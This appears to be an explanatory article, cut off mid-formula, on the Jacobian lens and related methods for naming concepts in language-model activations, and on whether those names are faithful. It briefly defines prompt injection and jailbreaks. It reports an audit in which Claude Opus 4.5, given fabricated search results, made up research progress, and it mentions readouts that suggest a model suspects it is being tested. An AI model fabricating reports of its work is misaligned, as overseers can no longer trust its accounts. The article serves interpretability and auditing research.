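# Reading model activations as named concepts: the Jacobian lens, related methods, and whether the names are faithful

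## Activations, directions and what a faithful name would be

Several methods in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, translate a language model's internal state into a short list of ordinary words. The most discussed is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When the model processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returns "spider" partway through, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the model's answer. Auditors would like to use such lists to find out whether a model has detected an attack or a possible test, or is pursuing a goal that its output never mentions. The lists are useful for this only if the words describe the internal state accurately, which they can fail to do in more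 than one way.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In one of Anthropic's examples, "crookedly" is split into pieces that include "ook" and "edly". The model turns each token into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention blocks move information between token positions, and other blocks process the information at a single position. Each block adds its result to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, likens it to a communication channel that every block can read from and write to. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

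At the first layer an activation holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer it holds the model's prediction of the next one. To extract that prediction, the model rescales the final activation $h_{\text{final}}$ and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{scores} = W_U \,\text{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$$

The unembedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and each row has as many entries as the activation. A token scores highly when the final activation points in the same direction as its row. So at the end of the network, each row gives a direction that is already labeled with its token.

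*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix $W_U$, so a middle layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. The Jacobian lens is an attempt to use the labels available at the end of the network to name directions in the middle layers.

### Concepts as directions

There is no reason to expect each of the several thousand numbers in a residual stream vector to stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word vectors. If we apply a random invertible transformation to all the vectors and undo it in the weights that come next, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something else.

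Researchers therefore look for directions. On this view an activation is a weighted sum,

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction for feature number $i$ (that the text is Spanish, say) and $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the picture of a model adjusting sliders, one per direction. The idea has an old piece of evidence behind it: in some word-vector models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It also has an engineering argument. Neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if an earlier layer stored it as a direction.

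In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect cases where this picture holds and cases where it doesn't. Strengthening one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. But several models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction captures. They conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

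In one of their cases, researchers had trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when they labeled the stone on each square as black or white. Accuracy on the same activations rose to 99% when they labeled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone with only the labels "black" and "white" to choose from would have badly underestimated what the model kept track of.

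Models also seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

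The price is interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon stand 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction even if the neighbour is completely off. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the general case as follows. If $b_i$ is the direction used to read feature $i$, the reading is

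$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle .$$

The term with $j=i$ is the signal. Every other term is leakage from another feature, and positive leakage inflates the reading. They prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough to keep all the errors small. A non-linear decoder needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. A model can therefore have a very large number of readable features, provided few of them are active together.

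Their formula also contains two directions per feature, $a_i$ and $b_i$, which can differ. A clean reading requires $b_i$ to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' $a_j$, but $b_i$ need not equal $a_i$. So the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the one along which the model stores it. These results are proved for idealised sums or shown in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. But the results do explain how the presence of a neighbouring concept might put a word in a list when the word's own concept is absent.

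### Probes, attacks and benign controls

Researchers traditionally read a direction with a probe, a simple, usually linear classifier that they train on activations to predict a label. To build one for Spanish, they would collect activations from Spanish and non-Spanish texts and fit the direction that best separates the two. The name comes from the researcher's labels with a probe and from the model's vocabulary with a lens. Because both sources are outside the activation, researchers need evidence that the name fits.

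Much of the evidence in this area concerns attacks on models. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in outside content that the model processes, to override the user's task. SC Media gives the example of an assistant that is asked to summarise a product review and obeys a command buried in it. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software vulnerabilities, uses a wider definition in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, which includes any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques, though attackers can combine them.

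A benign control is an input that contains no attack but otherwise resembles the attacks in length, topic and format. A good set would include some hard cases, such as a news article *about* prompt injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes a lens-based detector fitted on 680 pairs of clean and injected inputs. Pairing removes many accidental differences but not all, since a page with a planted instruction is normally longer than the same page without one. Researchers often summarise such comparisons as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input.

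### A model reads suspicious search results

The running example comes from the Anthropic work. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor sent back fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. In its reply, the model mentioned none of this and reported research progress it had made up.

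The Anthropic researchers applied the Jacobian lens at a position inside the fabricated results. The top entries in the readout, the ranked list of words that a lens returns, included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud", "poison" and the Chinese character for "fake". They concluded that the model had correctly identified a prompt injection and therefore left the results out of its reply.

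It is a natural reading, and quite possibly the right one. It also bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

For the information to be present, the activation would have to differ consistently from the model's activations on genuine search results about an equally alarming subject. A set of benign controls could establish this difference, but a single readout cannot.

*Does the word name it correctly?* "Fake" could refer to several things. The search results were fake, but the whole exchange was also a staged test, and elsewhere in the same work the researchers take "fake" as a sign that a model suspects it is in one. In another transcript, where a model plants a fabricated bug in some code, they connect the word with the model's own deception. Readers have to use the context to choose between these interpretations. Whether "injection" is correct depends on the definition.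 The results, as described, contained false allegations and no instructions, so they fit OWASP's wide definition better than the narrow one. "Prompt" may mean very little here, since the researchers report it elsewhere among the ordinary words (with "assistant", "chat" and "bot") that surface when a model starts a reply. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so a human reader has to join "prompt" and "injection" into one concept.

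*Does the model use it for the behaviour in question?* The model may have kept quiet about the search results because it had recognised an attack, or because it was reluctant to repeat damaging claims about its developer, whether or not it believed them. To decide between these explanations, one would remove the "fake" and "injection" directions from the activations and see whether the model then passes the allegations on. The researchers ran experiments of that type on other behaviours, but their account of this case rests on the transcript and the readouts.

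### Present, correctly named, used

Faithfulness has three parts: the information is in the activation, the word describes that information, and the model's behaviour depends on it. A few invented cases show how easily one part can hold without the others.

Suppose a security team takes a thousand short web pages of about the same length and hides a 300-word instruction in half of them. It then finds a direction that separates the two halves almost perfectly and labels it "attack". But the direction measures document length, which the model also represents. The activation contains real information and the separation is real, but the name is wrong. A long, harmless annual report will be flagged as an attack, and a six-word injection will be missed. The label "attack" is an artefact, a word that comes from the method or the data and not from a feature the model uses.

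An intervention can show that a model uses a direction even when the direction's name is wrong. Suppose the model in this example also reads long pages less carefully, and so follows hidden instructions in them less often. When the team removes the "attack" direction, the model follows more of the planted instructions. This shows that the direction affects whether the model follows them, but what the direction represents is still document length. The team could expose the mistake by testing inputs that only one of the two names fits, here long harmless pages and short attacks.

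The opposite failure is an accurate label on a direction that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. Suppose a direction labelled "Spanish" responds to Spanish letters, menus and court rulings but not to Portuguese or Italian ones. A user gives the model a Spanish letter and asks how many paragraphs it has. Erasing the direction doesn't change the count, because counting paragraphs doesn't depend on the language. If the user had asked for the word for "hello" in the letter's language, erasing it might well have changed the answer. A claim that a direction is used therefore needs to specify the task, since the model can use a direction for one task and not for another on the same text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens a signal without influence to a scoreboard, which follows a game but has no effect on it, and reports a real counterpart of the Spanish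 case.

Activations can also contain information that a lens doesn't name. For example, a model might represent, along one direction, that an email's sender is not the person the address suggests. No single token means that, so a lens limited to single tokens would return loosely related ones ("email", "strange") or nothing recognisable. An auditor who took the list of tokens as complete would miss this information.

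How much of this matters depends on how someone uses the words. A filter that only sends suspicious pages to a human reviewer can work even if the name is wrong, as long as the correlation behind it holds on new pages. An auditor who writes that the model omitted the search results *because it recognised an attack* needs all three parts.

### The workspace claim

Global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious access, describes the brain as many specialised processes working in parallel. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the representations that the lens finds play a similar role in a language model: the model can report them, call them up on request, reason with them and apply them to many different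 tasks, while much routine processing goes on without them. The Anthropic researchers take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

We can judge whether the words are faithful without settling that argument. *J-Space* sets three requirements for any claimed representation: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation serves different contexts and operations. The third is essential to a workspace but not to a faithful name. "Spider" could be the correct word for something that a single circuit uses to answer a single question about legs, even if the model has no workspace. A model could also have a genuine workspace whose contents a vocabulary of single tokens describes badly, and the researchers think the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

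## How the Jacobian lens gives each word a direction

The logit lens, the simplest way to get words out of a middle layer, treats that layer as if it were the last. It applies the model's output step, the rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. This works quite well near the end of the network, where little computation remains, but in earlier layers it often returns meaningless fragments. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* summarises earlier research which found that the logit lens also favours certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

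If a middle layer stores "fake" along a different direction from its row in $W_U$, the logit lens can't correct for the difference. The remaining layers convert the first direction into the second. The Jacobian lens estimates this conversion and applies it before using $W_U$ to look up the words.

### Computing the matrix

Take one prompt, a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$, and add a tiny vector $\delta$ to the activation there. The remaining layers carry the change forward and attention spreads it to later positions, so the final activation shifts at position $t$ and at every position $t'$ after it. Earlier positions stay as they were, because the model only passes information forward through the text. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

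$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian. If an activation has $d$ numbers, the Jacobian is a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the $j$-th number of the middle activation.

Every pair of positions in every prompt has its own Jacobian, which we can write as $D_{p,t,t'}$ for prompt $p$. The Anthropic researchers average them over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which they draw from text resembling the model's pretraining data:

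$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\,t,\,t'\ge t}\big[D_{p,t,t'}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the variables in its subscripts, which are the prompt $p$, the position $t$ of the nudge and the position $t'$ where its effect lands. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs in which $t'$ is at or after $t$, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. By count, then, the average mostly reflects an activation's effect on words further ahead, and only slightly its effect on the next word.

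To read an activation, the researchers replace all the layers after $\ell$ with this one matrix and leave the rest to the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $J_\ell h_\ell$ is the translated activation, and the softmax converts the vocabulary scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, without changing their order. Sorting these numbers gives the readout.

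The formula also gives each word a direction in the middle layer. Leave the norm aside for a moment and write $u_w$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to word $w$. The word's score is the inner product of $u_w$ with the translated activation, and we can regroup it:

$$u_w^\top (J_\ell h_\ell) = (u_w^\top J_\ell)\,h_\ell = v_w^\top h_\ell, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

The word's J-lens vector is $u_w^\top J_\ell$, which is row $w$ of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. The word scores highly when the activation points along this vector. Putting the norm back changes little, because it divides all the scores for an activation by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking. The norm's other parts are linear and can be folded into $W_U$ beforehand.

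*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes $v_w$ as the direction in which a small push of a given size raises the word's score the most, on average and to first order. Researchers can therefore use $v_w$ to insert a concept as well as to detect one. But $v_w$ reflects what the later layers respond to. As in Garg and colleagues' formula, this need not be the direction along which the earlier layers stored the concept.

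The construction makes two simplifications. A first-order approximation normally has a constant term based on a known point $h_0$, as in $f(h) \approx f(h_0) + J(h - h_0)$. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) points out that the Jacobian lens drops this term and multiplies the whole activation by a matrix that describes small changes. So $J_\ell h_\ell$ does not predict the final activation. The second simplification concerns the norm. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that because the norm's derivative varies with the context, averaging the Jacobians of the residual stream is not the same as averaging the effects on the words' scores.

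### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and its vocabulary has two words. The unembedding vector is $(1,0)$ for "fake" and $(0,1)$ for "tax". At some middle layer,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens reads $h$ directly. It gives "fake" a score of 3 and "tax" a score of 1, so "fake" comes first. The Jacobian lens first computes $Jh = (1,3)$, which gives "fake" a 1 and "tax" a 3. (The norm would alter the sizes of these scores but not their order.)

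The matrix shows that the later layers swap the two coordinates, so the first coordinate corresponds to "tax" in the middle of this model and to "fake" at the end. The J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J$, here $(0,1)$ for "fake" and $(1,0)$ for "tax", and their inner products with $h$ are again 1 and 3. An auditor who relied on the logit lens would report that the model had detected a forgery when it was only disposed to output words about tax.

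### Why the researchers average

According to the Anthropic researchers, a Jacobian from a single prompt combines the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the way the model uses the concept in that particular prompt. They average Jacobians across prompts to keep the general disposition and remove the prompt-specific use.

We can see this by supposing that the matrix above is the average of two prompts' Jacobians,

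$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Prompt A is a story about forged tax returns, in which anything that brings tax to mind also makes "fake" more likely. Prompt B is an official guide, in which it makes "fake" less likely. For the same $h = (3,1)$, the first matrix gives $(7,3)$, so "fake" ranks first even though the activation is mainly about tax. The second gives $(-5,3)$. Averaging the matrices cancels the two extra effects, and "tax" ranks first. However, the link between tax and forgery was real in prompt A, and the averaged lens can't show it.

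A model's computation can also be described exactly for a single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the non-linear parts of a model (the rescaling, the gates, the attention weights) at the values they take on one input sequence. This leaves a linear system with one matrix per input token. On open models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, these matrices reproduce the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' strongest output directions decode to words about bridges and the local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge.

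Golden's matrices hold only for the sequence they were computed from, so he has to recompute them for each new one. The direction for "fake" would therefore differ from one web page to the next, and the two pages' scores wouldn't be comparable. The averaged lens is approximate, but it has a fixed vector for each word, so the same vector can score both an attack and a benign control.

Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used Jacobians to derive a separate linear map for each relation. For example, the map for "plays instrument" takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They derived each map from prompts that express its relation, and measured the effect at the position of the object. The Jacobian lens averages over unrelated prompts and many output positions, and does not require choosing a relation in advance.

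### Training a map to match the output

The tuned lens is the other established alternative. It also uses a fitted map for each layer, a matrix plus a constant vector, but the map is trained so that its readout matches the model's final output distribution. This training rewards guessing the final output from early activations. If an early activation shows that the answer will be a color, the best-trained map's readout gives the likeliest color instead of the intermediate steps that lead to it.

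*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, explains the difference between a regression and a Jacobian using a model that is currently representing basketball. A regression predicts what the model will probably represent at the last layer, including everything that usually goes along with basketball. A Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to output if it represented basketball slightly more strongly. A change this small doesn't set off the further processing that basketball would normally trigger, so the result stays closer to what the activation already contains.

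There is a mathematical complication. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the matrix that a least-squares regression produces:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ maps a middle activation to the average of the final activations that follow, and Cov denotes a covariance matrix. This result would give the reviewer's two questions the same answer, but its proof treats the final activations as a function of only one middle activation. In a real model, they also depend on activations at other positions, which are correlated with that one. A regression therefore attributes part of the other activations' influence to the first, while a Jacobian excludes that influence by holding the others fixed.

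Real activations aren't Gaussian either. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues find that the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from the network's curvature are both smaller in layers closer to the output. That agrees with the Anthropic researchers' experience that the lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

### Which lens finds the hidden step

To compare the lenses, the Anthropic researchers assembled six sets of prompts. For each prompt, the model should work out a known word that is not in the prompt and is not the answer. The sets cover facts that take several steps, associations, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and checked whether the word was among the lens's top $k$ entries at any layer. They then combined the results for many values of $k$ into a single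 score, where 1 means the lens always ranks the word first.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a period or a line break, where the next token contains little information about the association or rhyme, so a lens that predicts the next token isn't useful there.

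In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a color that depends on identifying a planet. The Jacobian lens returns "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100) it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward and lists "Mars" lower down in some layers.

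When the researchers measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as it was trained to do. The Jacobian lens did worst, and through most of the network its predictions diverged from the model's output even more than the logit lens's did. The researchers regard this as a feature, and it probably is one for an auditor who can already see the output. But it also means that the six sets measure an ability that the Jacobian lens has and that training removed from the tuned lens.

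The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. For each lens, they removed the hidden word's direction from the activations and measured how far the output distribution moved. On the multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction moved it about twice as far as removing either of the others. Swapping one hidden word for another along J-lens vectors also changed the answer to the matching one more often, in all three models they tried. This is good evidence that J-lens vectors give better control over the computation. However, part of the advantage may come from how the vectors are derived. The researchers compute them from effects on the output, and removing a direction to which the output is sensitive ought to change the output.

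In the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens, logit lens and tuned lens all give different words. The tuned lens's matrix barely changes the activation there, and its better predictions come from its constant vector, which is the same for every input. Between about layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens's vectors turn towards the logit lens's, and the cosine similarity between them rises from near zero to around 0.7. The top words still mostly differ in this range, and this is where the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token.

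### Results on open models

Results outside Anthropic were broadly similar but less consistent. The invited reviewer and two colleagues fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and wrote new test sets suited to a weaker model. They replicated the results for translation and typos. The scores for associations looked poor, but related words ranked far higher than others, and the reviewer counts this as a success. They did not replicate the results for rhymes and arithmetic, perhaps because of errors in the experiments or the model's limited abilities. On the multi-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden step. The reviewer attributes this to easy questions with closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

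*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, used a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 11th and 61st in the whole vocabulary by layers 8–10, while the logit lens ranks it between 50,000th and 120,000th in the middle of the network. On Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens puts "Paris" at the top of its list six layers earlier than the logit lens does, with "France", the unstated intermediate step, just behind it. The presence of "France" is more informative, because "Paris" is the model's answer and a lens that only predicted the answer would also find it early.

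The same project checked how often each lens's top word matched the model's own next token. At layer 19 of the 7B model, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%, the reverse of what the Anthropic researchers found on Sonnet 4.5. On the 1.5B model, the logit lens did as well or better through the middle layers. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports no success with the Jacobian lens on another small model. These projects are informal, but it is worth running the logit lens alongside the Jacobian lens on models of this size.

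### Variations on the recipe

The Anthropic researchers varied most parts of the method and found the results fairly consistent. In one variant, they stopped the computation at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. This improved the results slightly and became their default for Sonnet 4.5, even though the formula refers to the final layer. In another variant, they froze the attention patterns, so a nudge could change what information moves between positions but not where the model attends. The resulting vectors sometimes had larger causal effects. Taking the median of the prompts' Jacobians instead of the mean made little difference.

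They also restricted the average to effects at the nudged position itself ($t'=t$), or to later positions only ($t'>t$). The invited review draws a stronger conclusion from these results than the paper does. It concludes that versions restricted to a single token are only slightly better than the logit lens, and that the rest of the advantage comes from including future tokens. For example, at the name "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" long before the word could come next. A lens that counts only immediate effects is less likely to detect it.

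The number of prompts matters little. With 10 prompts the lens already beats both older lenses, and going up to 1,000 brings modest gains. The reviewer calls the result from even a single prompt "pretty respectable". This seems consistent with the argument for averaging, since one prompt of 128 tokens already contributes thousands of position pairs.

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a small change at each position affects the final activation at each later one, and found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or are influenced by much of the earlier text. When they built the lens from only the top 10–20% of positions by this measure, it recovered hidden words significantly better. Their work is unfinished,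 but it suggests that a plain average over all pairs isn't the best way to build the lens.

The R-lens of Blank and colleagues is a more thorough change. It alters the rules for tracing effects backwards through the model without changing the model's forward computation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that this can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers.

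### What it costs, and which models have one

Fitting a lens requires no labeled data. It uses backward passes, the procedure that computes derivatives during training. One pass yields one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer, so each prompt needs one pass for each number in an activation. For a model with 4,096-number activations, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the full recipe of 1,000 prompts takes about 4.1 million passes, and ten prompts take about 41,000.

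Other people use far fewer prompts than Anthropic does. The reviewer's team used 25 for its main replication. It also fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on four prompts in about an hour with eight H200 GPUs, but did little to check the result. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that fitting a lens for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 prompts took about 11 hours on a laptop.

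Running the lens takes little computation by comparison. With 4,096-number activations and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, translating one activation takes about 17 million multiplications, and scoring the whole vocabulary takes about 525 million. To watch for only a few words, such as "fake" and "injection", researchers can compute those words' J-lens vectors once, after which scoring each word takes 4,096 multiplications per activation. The ranked list tends to contain near-duplicates, so researchers who want a shorter list can instead split the activation into a sum of a few J-lens vectors.

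Anthropic has published its code as a package called *jacobian-lens*, under the Apache 2.0 license. According to its documentation, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that by July 10, 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, could try the lens in a browser on 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. They could also download ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was Llama 70B. Volunteers have added others, including one for a small DeepSeek coding model and a series for Olmo 3 7B at successive stages of its training.

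A ready-made lens is specific to one exact version of a model, as *U-Space* (2026) points out. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens came from the base model, but *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied the version trained to follow instructions, so it fitted its own lens on 100 sequences and kept Neuronpedia's as a secondary check.

Mistakes in the fitting can be hard to notice. While fitting the Olmo lenses, their developer got the conventions wrong four times, for instance over whether "layer $\ell$" means the activation entering a block or leaving it. Each wrong version returned plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens exposed the errors. *JLence* uses two better checks. The first tests the readout code by setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which must reproduce the logit lens exactly. The second tests the Jacobian itself by changing activations slightly, rerunning the model and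 comparing the actual change with the predicted one. The two changes agreed to within about 2%.

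## How an activation is split into a short list of named concepts

The Jacobian lens scores every word in the vocabulary, which for many models means more than 100,000 scores per activation. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes these scores readable in three ways: it ranks all the words, scores a single word, or splits the activation into a short sum of named concepts.

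Ranking produced the list that included "fake" and "injection" for the suspicious search results. To score a single word, the researchers choose it in advance and take the inner product, or the cosine similarity, of the activation with the word's J-lens vector. The vector then serves as a probe without any training. Such scores can be used to test whether "fake" exceeds a threshold, and detectors built on named concepts rely on them. To express the activation as a short sum, the researchers solve for a few J-lens vectors whose sum approximates it.

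A ranking scores each word separately. If "fake", "faker" and "false" have similar vectors, anything in the activation that matches their shared direction raises all three scores, and together they can push a fainter concept off the list. In a sum, once "fake" has accounted for the part that the three words share, adding "faker" improves the fit very little, so the next place goes to a different concept. The researchers find lists made this way less redundant and use them to count active concepts. But whether a word appears in the sum depends on which words are already there. "False" could have the second-highest score in the vocabulary and still be missing, so its absence is weak evidence that the model isn't representing falsehood.

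### Solving for the sum

Write $v_w$ for the J-lens vector of word $w$ and $c_w$ for the amount of it in the sum. The problem is

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\| h - \sum_w c_w v_w \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } c_w \ge 0 \text{ and at most } k \text{ of the } c_w \text{ above zero.}$$

The first condition rules out negative amounts, because a sum with minus two units of "fake" would be hard to read as a list of concepts that are present. The second condition keeps the list short.

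Solving this exactly could mean checking every set of $k$ words. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $k = 25$ there are more than $10^{102}$ sets, so the researchers use gradient pursuit, an approximate method that adds one word at a time. In its standard form, adapted to non-negative amounts, it works like this:

1. Start with an empty list of words. The remainder $r$ is the whole activation $h$.
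2. Take the inner product of $r$ with every J-lens vector, after scaling the vectors to length 1. Add the word with the largest positive value to the list.
3. Adjust the amounts of *all* the listed words together. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the listed vectors, compute $g = V^\top r$ and add $\alpha g$ to the amounts, where $\alpha = \|g\|^2 / \|Vg\|^2$ is the step that reduces the error most. Set any amount that has become negative to zero.
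4. Subtract the new sum from $h$ to get a new $r$, and go back to step 2 until the list has $k$ words.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method called orthogonal matching pursuit. It differs in step 3, where it solves for the best amounts exactly instead of taking one step towards them. Both methods choose each word based on what is left of the activation at that point, and don't check whether a different earlier choice would have been better.

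### The J-space is a union of cones

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, and a model normally has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. According to the Anthropic researchers, these vectors typically span the whole residual stream. If we allowed any number of words and negative weights, we could write every activation, and even random noise, exactly as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors in infinitely many ways. The subspace they span therefore can't separate nameable content from the rest.

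The restriction to a few non-negative amounts determines the shape of the J-space. In three-dimensional space, the non-negative sums of two J-lens vectors fill a flat wedge with its tip at the origin, called a cone. Each choice of $k$ words gives one cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It isn't a linear subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each. Two activations made of 25 words each can add up to one that needs 50, and reversing the sign of a J-space activation usually takes it out of the J-space.

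An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this union, and its non-J-space component is the difference. No single projection matrix can extract the J-space component from every activation, so researchers have to solve the problem again each time. (The paper's formal appendix is a little loose here. Its text describes cones of non-negative sums, but its formula uses linear spans, which also allow negative amounts.)

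### A good fit with the wrong words

Limiting the number of words reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the J-lens vectors for "money", "lie" and "fraud" are

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1), \qquad c = (0.6,\, 0.8).$$

Suppose a model reads a page that mentions money in one paragraph and an unrelated lie in another. Its activation is $h = a + b = (1, 1)$, which we built from "money" and "lie" without including "fraud".

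The inner products with $h$ are 1 for "money", 1 for "lie" and 1.4 for "fraud", so "fraud" ranks first, and gradient pursuit also picks it first. If the list can hold only one word, the best fit is $1.4c = (0.84, 1.12)$. The error is $(0.16, -0.12)$. Its squared length is 0.04 and the activation's is 2, so "fraud" alone explains 98% of the activation's squared length.

If the list may hold two words, the next candidate is "money", whose inner product with the error is 0.16. "Lie" has an inner product of −0.12 and doesn't qualify. The best amounts for the two listed words are

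$$0.25a + 1.25c = (0.25 + 0.75,\; 1.00) = (1, 1),$$

which is an exact fit. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds these amounts at once, while gradient pursuit approaches them over repeated adjustments. The sum we started from, $a + b$, is also exact, also has two words and also uses only positive amounts, but the procedure never reaches it. The ban on negative amounts does eliminate one alternative, since "lie" and "fraud" without "money" would need −0.33 of "lie". With three words we can mix the two exact solutions in any proportion, for example $0.625a + 0.5b + 0.625c$.

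An auditor who saw "fraud 1.25, money 0.25" next to a perfect reconstruction would have no hint that anything was wrong, because both descriptions fit perfectly.

Three vectors in two dimensions are bound to overlap, so the example exaggerates. A standard result on sparse sums tells us how much room a real dictionary would need. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two vectors in the dictionary. An exact sum of $k$ vectors is guaranteed to be the only one that short if

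$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

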